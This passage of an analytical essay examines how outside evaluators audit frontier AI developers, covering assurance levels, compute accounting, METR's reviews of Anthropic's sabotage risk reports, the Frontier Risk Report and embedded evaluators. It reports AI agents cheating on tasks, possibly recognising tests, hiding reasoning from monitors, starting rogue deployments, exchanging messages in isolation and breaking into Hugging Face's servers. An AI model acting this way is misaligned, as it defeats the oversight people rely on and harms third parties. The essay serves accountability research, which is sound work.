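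### How far secure enclaves have got

Sometimes the developer doesn't want to hand over the model, and the evaluator doesn't want the developer to see her questions, perhaps because they describe how to make a weapon. A secure enclave is a computer chip designed for this situation. The manufacturer builds in a secret key that nobody else knows, so each side can encrypt its material in a way that only this chip can read. The chip also produces a fingerprint of the software it is running, so both sides can check, before they send anything, that it will run the agreed test and release only the agreed result.

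OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports a small trial with staff from Anthropic and AISI. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an open-source model from 2019, as a stand-in for its own, and AISI hosted public questions from a biology dataset. PySyft ran on an NVIDIA H100 chip with enclave technology. Neither side had a secret to protect, so the trial mostly showed that the two organisations' computers could work together in this way.

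OpenMined's later post *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* likewise says the 2024 trial gave useful feedback on security and ease of use but fell short of the central milestone. According to the post's title, a later evaluation reached it. This is OpenMined's account of its own software, and one success with a proprietary model is still far from routine use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still described the tests as limited to small systems outside production, and Charnock and colleagues thought such tools needed to become more efficient and easier to operate. NIST, the American standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer's model and the data owner's data.

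*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists several other techniques that OpenMined combines with enclaves, including zero-knowledge proofs. With such a proof, a company can show an auditor that a statement about its model is true without revealing anything else about the model. According to Brundage and colleagues, however, the computations are still too slow for practical use at scale.

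Even a perfect enclave would only establish that a certain test ran on a certain model. The company chose which model to put in.

### From access to assurance

Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels apply to an audit's conclusion, and usually to the company as a whole. At AAL-1, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust. At each higher level she trusts the company less and checks more, and at AAL-4 she assumes that it will cheat if it can.

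| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Main evidence | Black-box tests, company statements, interviews with key staff | Grey-box tests, samples of logs, computing records, records of decisions, interviews across departments | White-box access to all models, any record or relevant employee, compute accounting, continuous monitoring | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams |
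| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Negligence, cherry-picked results, staff ignoring policy in the areas examined | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that are hard to bring out; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |
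| Estimated cost | $300,000–600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Achievable already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |
| Seen from late 2026 | Available | Forecast date has passed | A few months away | About a year away |

The paper gives its cost estimates with very high uncertainty. Its dates also depend on investment. AAL-2 needed it for standard methods and for ways to protect trade secrets, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon. The dates are forecasts of when the methods could work, not of when a company would agree to them. According to METR, snapshots of a single model were still the standard in June 2026, when AAL-2 should have been about ready.

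Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They concede that some other fields wouldn't consider an engagement like AAL-1 an audit.

An evaluator who spends six weeks with AL3 access to one model may understand it better than most of the company's engineers. But if she relies on the company's word for everything else, her conclusion about the company still provides no more than AAL-1 assurance.

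### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer says it disclosed every large training run it carried out last year. The claim is worth checking because an undisclosed run could have produced a model that no outsider has tested.

At AAL-1, the auditor gets a written statement about the company's training. She may test the released model for weeks, but she can't learn from its answers whether another model exists. If the statement is false, she almost certainly won't find out, so she can honestly report only that the company made the statement.

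At AAL-2, the auditor also sees samples of the company's training logs and records of how it allocated its computing hardware. She might notice chips that appear in the budget but in no project, and ask what they were used for. She can confirm that the runs she sampled happened as described. But the company compiled the records, and Brundage and colleagues think she would still miss an undisclosed run.

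At AAL-3, she uses compute accounting, which means adding up what all the hardware did. Suppose the company has 100,000 chips, which provide 9 million chip-days of work over 90 days. Disclosed training runs took 5 million, serving customers took 3 million, and repairs and idle time took 0.7 million, leaving 0.3 million unexplained. If she and the company have agreed that a large run is one that takes at least 1 million chip-days, the gap is too small to contain one. With a threshold of 0.2 million, the gap could contain a large run.

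Her conclusion also depends on the other numbers being accurate. The company might have labelled a training run as customer service, or rented chips that are missing from the list. AAL-3 therefore calls for cryptographic records of what the hardware did and for monitoring over several years. Even then, she has to assume that nobody has tampered with the monitors.

At AAL-4, the auditor doesn't assume this. Independent teams check each other's work, and specialists destroy samples of the hardware to look for signs of tampering. Employees can earn rewards for reporting computing power that the company left out. Brundage and colleagues have treaties in mind, such as one between the United States and China in which neither side would take the other's word. The auditors could hope to rule out even fairly small secret runs, unless the company has invented a way to cheat that nobody else had thought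 of.

### Correct evidence and complete evidence

The four auditors differ mainly in whether they can find something the company didn't show them. Evidence is correct if the claims in it are true, and complete if the company has left out nothing that would change the conclusion. A list of twelve genuine training runs is correct, but it is incomplete if the company left out a thirteenth that would change the conclusion.

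An auditor checks correctness by tracing what she received back to its source, for example by picking a run from the list and looking for its logs. This can't reveal a run missing from the list, however carefully she examines the twelve that are on it. To check completeness, she has to start from something else, such as an invoice for chips or a remark by an engineer, and see whether the list accounts for it.

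Most of the access in AL1 to AL3 helps with correctness. White-box tools improve the auditor's findings about the model she is given, and transcripts let her check the company's scores. Some of the access also helps with completeness, since a full set of internal reports may mention a system she hadn't heard of. But the access levels don't include compute accounting, the main technical check for hidden models. This omission is reasonable because Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for evaluations of a particular model, but it means AL3 shouldn't be read as a verdict on a company.

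Some activities missing from a company's account use hardly any computing power. Brundage and colleagues mention someone switching off a safety feature or carrying the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Adding up chip-days would not reveal either act. To detect such cases, they rely partly on whistleblowers, with protected channels and rewards for reporting. They also suggest comparing a company's private documents with its public ones, since a system that appears in only one set would need explaining.

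No auditor can check that she has seen everything, and she doesn't need to. A missing test of a small model that the company abandoned probably wouldn't change her conclusions. Financial auditors have customary thresholds for what is large enough to matter, but AI auditors haven't yet agreed on any.

### When the company says no

Sometimes an auditor knows what evidence is missing because she asked for it and the company refused. If the refusal is unjustified, Brundage and colleagues recommend an adverse inference, which means counting the refusal against the company's claim instead of treating the missing evidence as neutral.

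Under ISA 705 and AS 3105, two standards for financial auditors, an auditor who can't get enough evidence usually qualifies her opinion or declines to give one. She doesn't declare the accounts false. An AI auditor could likewise write that she was unable to confirm a company's claim about its training runs, and explain why.

How suspicious she should be depends on how often an innocent company would also refuse. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain log contains something damaging. Companies with something to hide would refuse to show it 60% of the time. Companies with nothing to hide would refuse 20% of the time, because they worry about trade secrets. After a refusal, the chance that the log is damaging is

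0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 43%.

That is a good reason to keep asking, but a poor basis for an accusation. Suppose the auditor offers to send one member of a clean team to read the log on the company's premises, and innocent companies then refuse only 2% of the time. If guilty companies refuse as often as before, the chance that a company that refuses is guilty rises to 88%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate another use for secure rooms and controlled interfaces. Such arrangements remove legitimate reasons for refusing, so a refusal becomes stronger evidence of guilt.

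Brundage and colleagues also want a fair arbitration process, since auditors can ask for too much. But in a voluntary audit the company can end the engagement, and then an adverse inference is useful only if the auditor is free to publish it.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI systems, has tried to set a minimum with a standard called AEF-1 (2025). Its first author, Conrad Stosz, is also one of Brundage's co-authors. Both January papers draw on it, and between them they report these main conditions:

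- Evaluators get enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are evaluating. Where relevant, this includes the system prompt, information about training, the company's earlier test results and known weaknesses. If users can fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well.
- Evaluators decide how to measure a property, how to bring it out, and what counts as success or failure.
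- Payment doesn't depend on the result, and evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.
- Readers learn who did the evaluation, what it covered, what limits there were on access, and what restrictions there were on publication.

An AL1 evaluation could meet these modest demands, but they would still rule out some common arrangements, such as a system card that mentions outside testing without naming the testers.

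The weak point in AEF-1 is the word "enough", because how much access is enough depends on the question being asked. If a developer asks only whether its public chatbot refuses a certain set of dangerous requests, black-box access may well be enough, and the evaluation can meet the standard without examining the company's more dangerous systems. AEF-1 doesn't prevent this, but a reader who sees the scope and the limits on access can at least tell how narrow the question was.

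## What outside evaluators have been given

METR is the easiest evaluator through which to trace how much access developers have given since 2023, because it has worked with several of them and often publishes the terms of its access. According to METR's *Updates*, it began as ARC Evals, a project of the non-profit Alignment Research Center. It has since expanded from testing models to reviewing companies' risk reports and, in 2026, investigating incidents.

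### Tests before release

METR published its first model evaluation, of GPT-4 and an early Claude, in March 2023, and by September 2026 it had evaluated Claude Opus 5.5. The table lists some of the terms on which METR and others have tested models before or around release.

| Model | Evaluator | Report or release | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude | METR, then ARC Evals | March 2023 | Both developers cooperated |
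| o3 | Several outside assessors | April 2025 | Early checkpoints and final launch candidates |
| GPT-5 | METR | August 2025 | Access before release, with chain of thought; OpenAI answered a checklist |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Several outside evaluators | September 2025 | About a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | November 2025 | Access before release; OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | April and May 2026 | Two checkpoints, the first older than the version Anthropic's partners used |
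| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | June 2026 | Access before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | September 2026 | Access before release |

The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had little time to run anything beyond their existing tests. Some reports came out too late for customers to use at launch. METR published its evaluation of GPT-4o in August 2024, about three months after the model's release.

METR has written that its earlier arrangements also required it to submit some evaluation reports to companies for approval. Evaluators who know that a company will read their draft may soften it before anyone asks, so a company's decision to change nothing is only moderate evidence that it had no influence.

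Under METR's confidentiality policy, staff must base comments about a developer only on public information, so a researcher who has seen something worrying in an unreleased model can't hint at it in an interview. Developers would probably share much less without a rule like this, but because of it outsiders learn almost nothing beyond the published report.

The GPT-5 evaluation went further than earlier ones because METR could look for signs that its scores were too low or too high. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), it had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also found many cases of cheating on the tasks.

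OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of assumptions that METR's conclusions depended on. METR later used a similar checklist with Anthropic and published the questions. It asked the company to confirm, among other things, that:

- nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce the abilities METR wanted to measure;
- METR had enough access to get results close to the best the company had seen internally;
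- the chain of thought was the model's actual reasoning, unsummarised, and the company had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions;
- the company knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be.

The last item deals directly with curated evidence. The company still decides what to send, but if it leaves out something important, it has to either tell METR or make a false statement. METR reported that OpenAI's answers made it more confident in its results. But the answers were still attestations, and a company can give a wrong answer in good faith, as Anthropic seems to have done when it filled in the checklist a few weeks later.

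### The October 2025 review

Anthropic's answers were part of a different arrangement, in which METR reviewed the company's argument that its models were safe enough. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and concluded that it was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for obligations it might later have under its safety policy, and published it with an internal review and METR's review.

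METR worked on its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) from 20 August to late October 2025. According to the review, Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research about an early Opus 4 checkpoint that Apollo had tested. This was useful because Apollo's staff didn't work for Anthropic.

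The most interesting exchange concerned the chain of thought. If a company penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and a harmless-looking chain of thought is then much weaker evidence that the model has no such intentions. Anthropic first said that there had been a negligible amount of such pressure in training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR would have struggled to discover this from the model's behaviour, so it depended on Anthropic to investigate properly and report an inconvenient result.

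METR also tried to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could contact these volunteers and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. One interview is weak evidence: if one in five knowledgeable employees would have noticed a false answer, a single interview has a 20% chance of exposing it, and ten independent interviews have an 89% chance.

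METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power went into Opus 4 compared with earlier models, so it had to take them on trust. These estimates mattered for judging how much more capable Opus 4 might be.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. The company had removed details of how it filters training data, how it trains its models and how the model generations differ. METR thought the stated reasons were fair, and confirmed that the public version marked every redaction. Readers of that version couldn't have judged whether the missing passages undermined the argument. METR asked Anthropic to summarise some of the removed material on differences in capability, and Anthropic then added a description of what it had shared with METR.

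METR agreed that the risk was low, but disputed part of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need any written reasoning to recognise a test or to act on a bad motive, so people reading its chain of thought could miss both. It therefore also thought Anthropic had been too confident that evaluation awareness had not distorted its tests. METR was reassured partly by the model's limited ability and by its own experience with earlier models, but that kind of argument gets weaker as models improve.

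Anthropic changed its risk report in response to METR's drafts. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant. The changes improved the risk report, but people who read only the final documents can't see how many issues METR originally raised.

### Later reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR received Anthropic's next risk report, on Claude Opus 4.6, on 11 February 2026. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again shared the unredacted text and a draft internal review, and it answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic redacted five passages from the public version. METR thought publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without helping the public understand the risk much better, though it thought part of one passage could safely have stayed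 in.

Anthropic had tested how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention, and the public results looked worrying. The company privately told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had problems nobody had caught.

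METR's first major objection was that Opus 4.6 might have recognised that the situations in Anthropic's alignment tests were artificial, and that Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. Its second was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do by itself, since it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, and was more confident of this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

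The survey came up again in May, when METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models could not yet automate research. The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 49%.

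Five of the 16 employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. A reader of only the public report could have criticised the survey's wording, but could not have found the miscount.

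METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five people, but it noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR wrote a second version of its review for the corrected report that it expected Anthropic to publish, and recommended that people read the original version. Pointing readers to the original is sensible, because otherwise a company could fix a fault before publication and leave readers with a review that no longer mentions it.

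| Review | What METR used | Anthropic's control over METR's text | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, test data, checklist, interviews | Reviewed it before publication; changed nothing | Low sabotage risk; some overconfident reasoning |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers | Could veto it; METR reworded one point | Very low but not negligible risk; several weak arguments |
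| May 2026 | Report, supplement, survey questions, written answers | Could veto it; no redactions | Very low risk, but inadequate evidence in the report |
| October 2026 | Internal version of the report only | Could veto it; no redactions | Low risk; doubts about the method |
| November 2026 | Private version of the report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information | Low risk, but a warning threshold plausibly crossed |

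Anthropic would have found it awkward to use a veto in March or May, because METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, and people would have asked why if no review had appeared. METR wrote at the time that it wanted to replace the general veto with a right to redact.

The two reviews from autumn 2026 concern different parts of the same report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). That report covered Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, Model 2, whereas the company's first risk report had covered models already on sale. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight. They used only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic redacted none of their review. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarises the review as questioning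 the method while affirming that the risk is low.

METR had much more information for the November review. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

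METR's earlier complaints had mostly been about weak arguments for conclusions it accepted. This one was about whether a model had reached a threshold Anthropic had set for itself. Better access may not have caused the disagreement, because the models had also become more capable. Still, having the underlying data as well as the company's argument lets a reviewer reach a different answer, not just point out that the argument is weak.

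The two reviews also show why redactions are a poor measure of openness. The October review has no redactions, but its reviewers had seen only one document. A company that shares its most sensitive data will want to keep more of it out of the published review.

### The Frontier Risk Report

The reviews all started from a case Anthropic had written, about risks and models it had selected. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote the assessment itself, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

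The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and followed four steps:

1. Each company gave METR its most capable internal model or models, with the raw chain of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish.
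4. METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not as a request for approval.

After companies commented on the draft, METR made minor edits and additions and published it in May. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The evidence included 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

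This was a large improvement on testing one model shortly before its release. METR asked for the most capable internal model, so a company couldn't send its best-behaved public product, and the test date didn't depend on a launch. METR could also combine what it learned about a model with what it learned about the company's monitoring, which matters because a model that is willing to misbehave is less dangerous in a company that would notice quickly. But METR still relied on each company to say honestly which internal model was the most capable.

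METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company could leave for any reason, without METR revealing that it had taken part, until it had approved some of its non-public information for the report. This probably made it easier for companies to join something new, but it also means that readers can't know whether the four companies in the report were the only ones that began, or whether others left because their results were worse.

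Letting companies withdraw without public notice can also be unfair to companies that never joined, because readers may suspect that they dropped out. The Decoder lists Amazon among the companies with which METR has run pilot projects on risk assessment, but Amazon isn't in the report. That may well have been a separate project. A public list of the companies that started would show whether Amazon was one of them.

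The participating companies could also redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves. METR noted this in the text only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that this judgement was subjective, and that the companies removed a number of interesting details supporting its main claims without any note, although it thought these omissions wouldn't change the conclusion.

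METR is unusually frank about how its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A company with poor monitoring therefore had less to fear from the report than from a ranking, and its customers couldn't use the report to choose a safer competitor.

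METR stands by its conclusions despite these pressures, and they are more believable because the companies would not have chosen to advertise them. The terms probably limited what readers learned about individual companies more than they changed METR's view of the industry.

### The second exercise

METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026. It has since done a second risk assessment exercise, covering August to October, but this one examined only Anthropic, focusing on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR published it on 5 November after an 11-week investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The November review of Anthropic's risk report resulted from the same work.

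ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He wrote that METR had received benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of how models were progressing and interviews with researchers, and had been completely free to form its own conclusions. The Indian Express adds that Anthropic identified three recent unreleased models to METR under codenames, along with one from 2022.

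METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The unreleased models mattered for this estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone who looked only at public models could attribute the change to a single jump with Claude Mythos and think the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The internal models make that explanation hard to believe. An evaluator who sees only released models could therefore get the trend wrong, even if she measures them all correctly.

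The estimate still depends on Anthropic's data. The scores come from the company's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the company supplied the results for models that were not commercially available. METR also reported that users of the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. It got this figure from informal Slack polls and interviews, and had itself warned in May that people are often poor judges of how much AI affects their work. The benchmark trend is better evidence of acceleration than these users' estimates.

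The public version omits much of METR's reasoning. thezvi quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, and notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is missing. Readers therefore have to rely largely on METR's word for one of its most important conclusions, that it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

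McCandlish conceded that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and that explaining what was driving the speedup could show others how to go faster. The second reason is a serious one, since METR is worried about this kind of acceleration. But it also justifies secrecy about whatever matters most, and the company making it benefits commercially from that secrecy. Another outside reviewer with access to the full version could check METR's reasoning without making the details public.

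Companies have some reason to worry about leaks from evaluators, too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they accessed no sensitive information.

By this point Anthropic had given up a good deal of control. METR could study models the company had not released, question its researchers, and tell readers when redactions affected the findings. But Anthropic still took part voluntarily, supplied the data, and decided which findings the public could read. Readers also couldn't tell whether Anthropic was unusually fast or just more open than other developers, because no comparable study of OpenAI, Google or Meta was available.

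### Investigations after incidents

At least one outside evaluator has investigated an incident, which a company can't schedule. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, working in partnership with OpenAI, published a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration on 26 August.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the agents wanted to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. It also found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody could have learned this much about the agents' motives from Hugging Face's side alone. METR's different explanation shows why it helps to let someone other than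 the developer read the transcripts.

A company has fewer opportunities to curate the records of an incident than the material for a planned test. The agents wrote those messages before anyone knew METR would read them, and OpenAI couldn't go back and choose a better-behaved model or a stricter configuration. The victim of a break-in also has its own records, which could reveal what a developer leaves out. California's DMV similarly learned from another agency what Cruise had not told it.

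But the company still holds most of the evidence, and often has to find it before it can share it. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material to share with METR.

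Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident itself, and there is no sign that the company had hidden it. The first list was correct but incomplete because Anthropic had searched quickly and in the wrong place. Having to prepare records for an outsider exposed the gap before the outsider had read them.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

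Finding all four cases is reassuring, but four are too few to show that the search misses very little. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would have about a 6% chance of finding all four, and one that caught 80% would have about a 41% chance. The result is therefore evidence against a very poor search, but it is compatible with one that misses one incident in five. Another possible weakness is that Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude models. In March, METR had recommended that Anthropic use several different language models for important reviews, in case one of them missed something or colluded.

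METR is conducting a separate investigation of AI hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express. The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that companies log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them in depth. The investigators would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were on and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would also ask whether any agents tried to deceive people, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

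The last question is hard to answer from records, since transcripts show only what the agents did that day. METR therefore wants investigators to be able to run the same models in similar situations, changing one detail at a time. It also wants access to training data, hoping to trace the behaviour to the training that caused it. Investigators who received only a company's logs could describe the incident but probably couldn't explain why it happened.

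Investigators also need the company to keep the evidence. By the time they arrive, it may have replaced the model or deleted the agents' configuration. And they can investigate only incidents that someone has noticed. Outside evaluators can sometimes notice incidents too, as when AISI recently reported one that occurred during its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Evaluators who run the test can keep their own transcripts, so they don't have to rely on the developer to find them.

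## Evaluators working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work in the developer's office with their own logins and access close to an employee's, so they can look for transcripts themselves. METR tried this in placements of about three weeks, at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI that summer, which showed that a developer could let outsiders into its systems. In the autumn both companies promised to go further, but the terms they then agreed with evaluators were very different.

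### Apollo's argument

A clear statement of the case for embedding is Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from 29 September. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some of the most severe risks of losing control of a model arise while the developer is using it internally, often long before release.
2. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model.
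3. Tests of the final checkpoint, shortly before release, miss both.
4. Evaluators therefore need to work inside the company, with access equivalent to an employee's.

The attack on Hugging Face supports the claim about timing, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test. Apollo points out that nobody could have caught it by testing a final checkpoint. Apollo also worries that a misaligned model might start a rogue deployment inside the company or sabotage the training of its successor, and either could happen before the model reaches customers.

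Apollo's examples of questions about procedures are whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Two companies could run equally dangerous models, but one might stop a rogue agent within a minute while the other learned about it from news reports. A tester who only sends prompts to a model can't tell whether anyone reads the monitors' alerts.

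So the third premise is nearly true by definition for procedures. It is a little too strong for risks that arise early, because a bad tendency that appears in training may persist in the final checkpoint. A late test could reveal it, though possibly after the damage is done.

The premises establish that evaluators should start earlier and see how the company works, but not that they need to work in its offices. METR got internal models and private information about monitoring for its Frontier Risk Report without moving into anyone's office. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) accept that embedded evaluators could in theory work remotely, but prefer the office because sensitive material doesn't have to leave the building, staff are on hand to explain it, and unexpected findings are easier to follow up. For example, an evaluator in the office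 who notices an odd alert can open the log and ask a nearby engineer about it, while a remote evaluator has to write a request and wait for somebody to interpret the alert.

These are good reasons to embed evaluators, but they don't make embedding strictly necessary. Apollo also had an interest in the conclusion, since it was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator when it published the argument.

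### What a desk in the office changes

When evaluators work from outside a company, the company can choose the model and configuration they test, the records they see, the people they interview and the timing. Giving evaluators access like an employee's weakens the company's control over all of these, though not equally.

Placing evaluators inside the company probably helps most with the problem of timing. A company can curate what evaluators see during a two-day visit, but doing so for a year takes almost as much effort as meeting the standard. This depends on the evaluator staying, because a six-week placement with a start date in the contract is a longer scheduled audit.

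The evaluator can also check which filters are currently running on the systems employees use, instead of assuming that a staging server matches them. She can search the incident database herself and see every report rather than only the ones someone sends her, though the database includes only what employees wrote down.

If staff can talk freely to an evaluator working inside the company, she can hear from people the company would not have chosen for interviews. An engineer who saw a colleague skip a step, for example, may mention it over lunch. She loses this advantage if she may speak only to people the company has approved.

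Of the choices a company makes in an audit, the choice of which model to test is the hardest to take away from it. An evaluator inside the company can see which models the employees around her use and ask to test them, but employees don't know about every project either. A company that restricts a sensitive training run to twenty people could hide it from her and truthfully say that she has the same access as most of the staff.

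The company still chooses the evaluator and usually has a say in the question she investigates and the report she publishes, so the terms of a placement matter at least as much as the desk. Charnock and colleagues, writing for the research organisation GovAI, recommend the following:

- Evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They also get anything else they ask for, unless the company has a specific reason to refuse and tells them what it is.
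- The assessment is continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.
- The company has a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and evaluators say whether the redactions matter to their conclusions.
- A named senior employee has to respond to the findings. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body and, as the practice matures, to the government if that fails.

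In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that embedding evaluators may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September that called for the industry to pace the development of frontier AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step. According to Charnock and colleagues, he wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host them because outsiders need a way to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a matching pledge the same day and promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no specific commitments.

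The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a large consulting firm, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly and was discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Anthropic acknowledged that the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding remained unsettled.

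A proposal METR published on 14 October asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication of assessments, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter because an employee is unlikely to criticise her manager while someone from the legal department takes notes. Even a company that can't block a report could delay it for three months, by which time it may have replaced the model the report describes. Unless readers know what the evaluators could examine, they can't tell whether "we found no problem" means that the evaluators looked and found none or weren't able to look.

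METR also wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access to the company's code and infrastructure, including its training code and simulation tools, as an employee studying the same questions.

### METR at Anthropic

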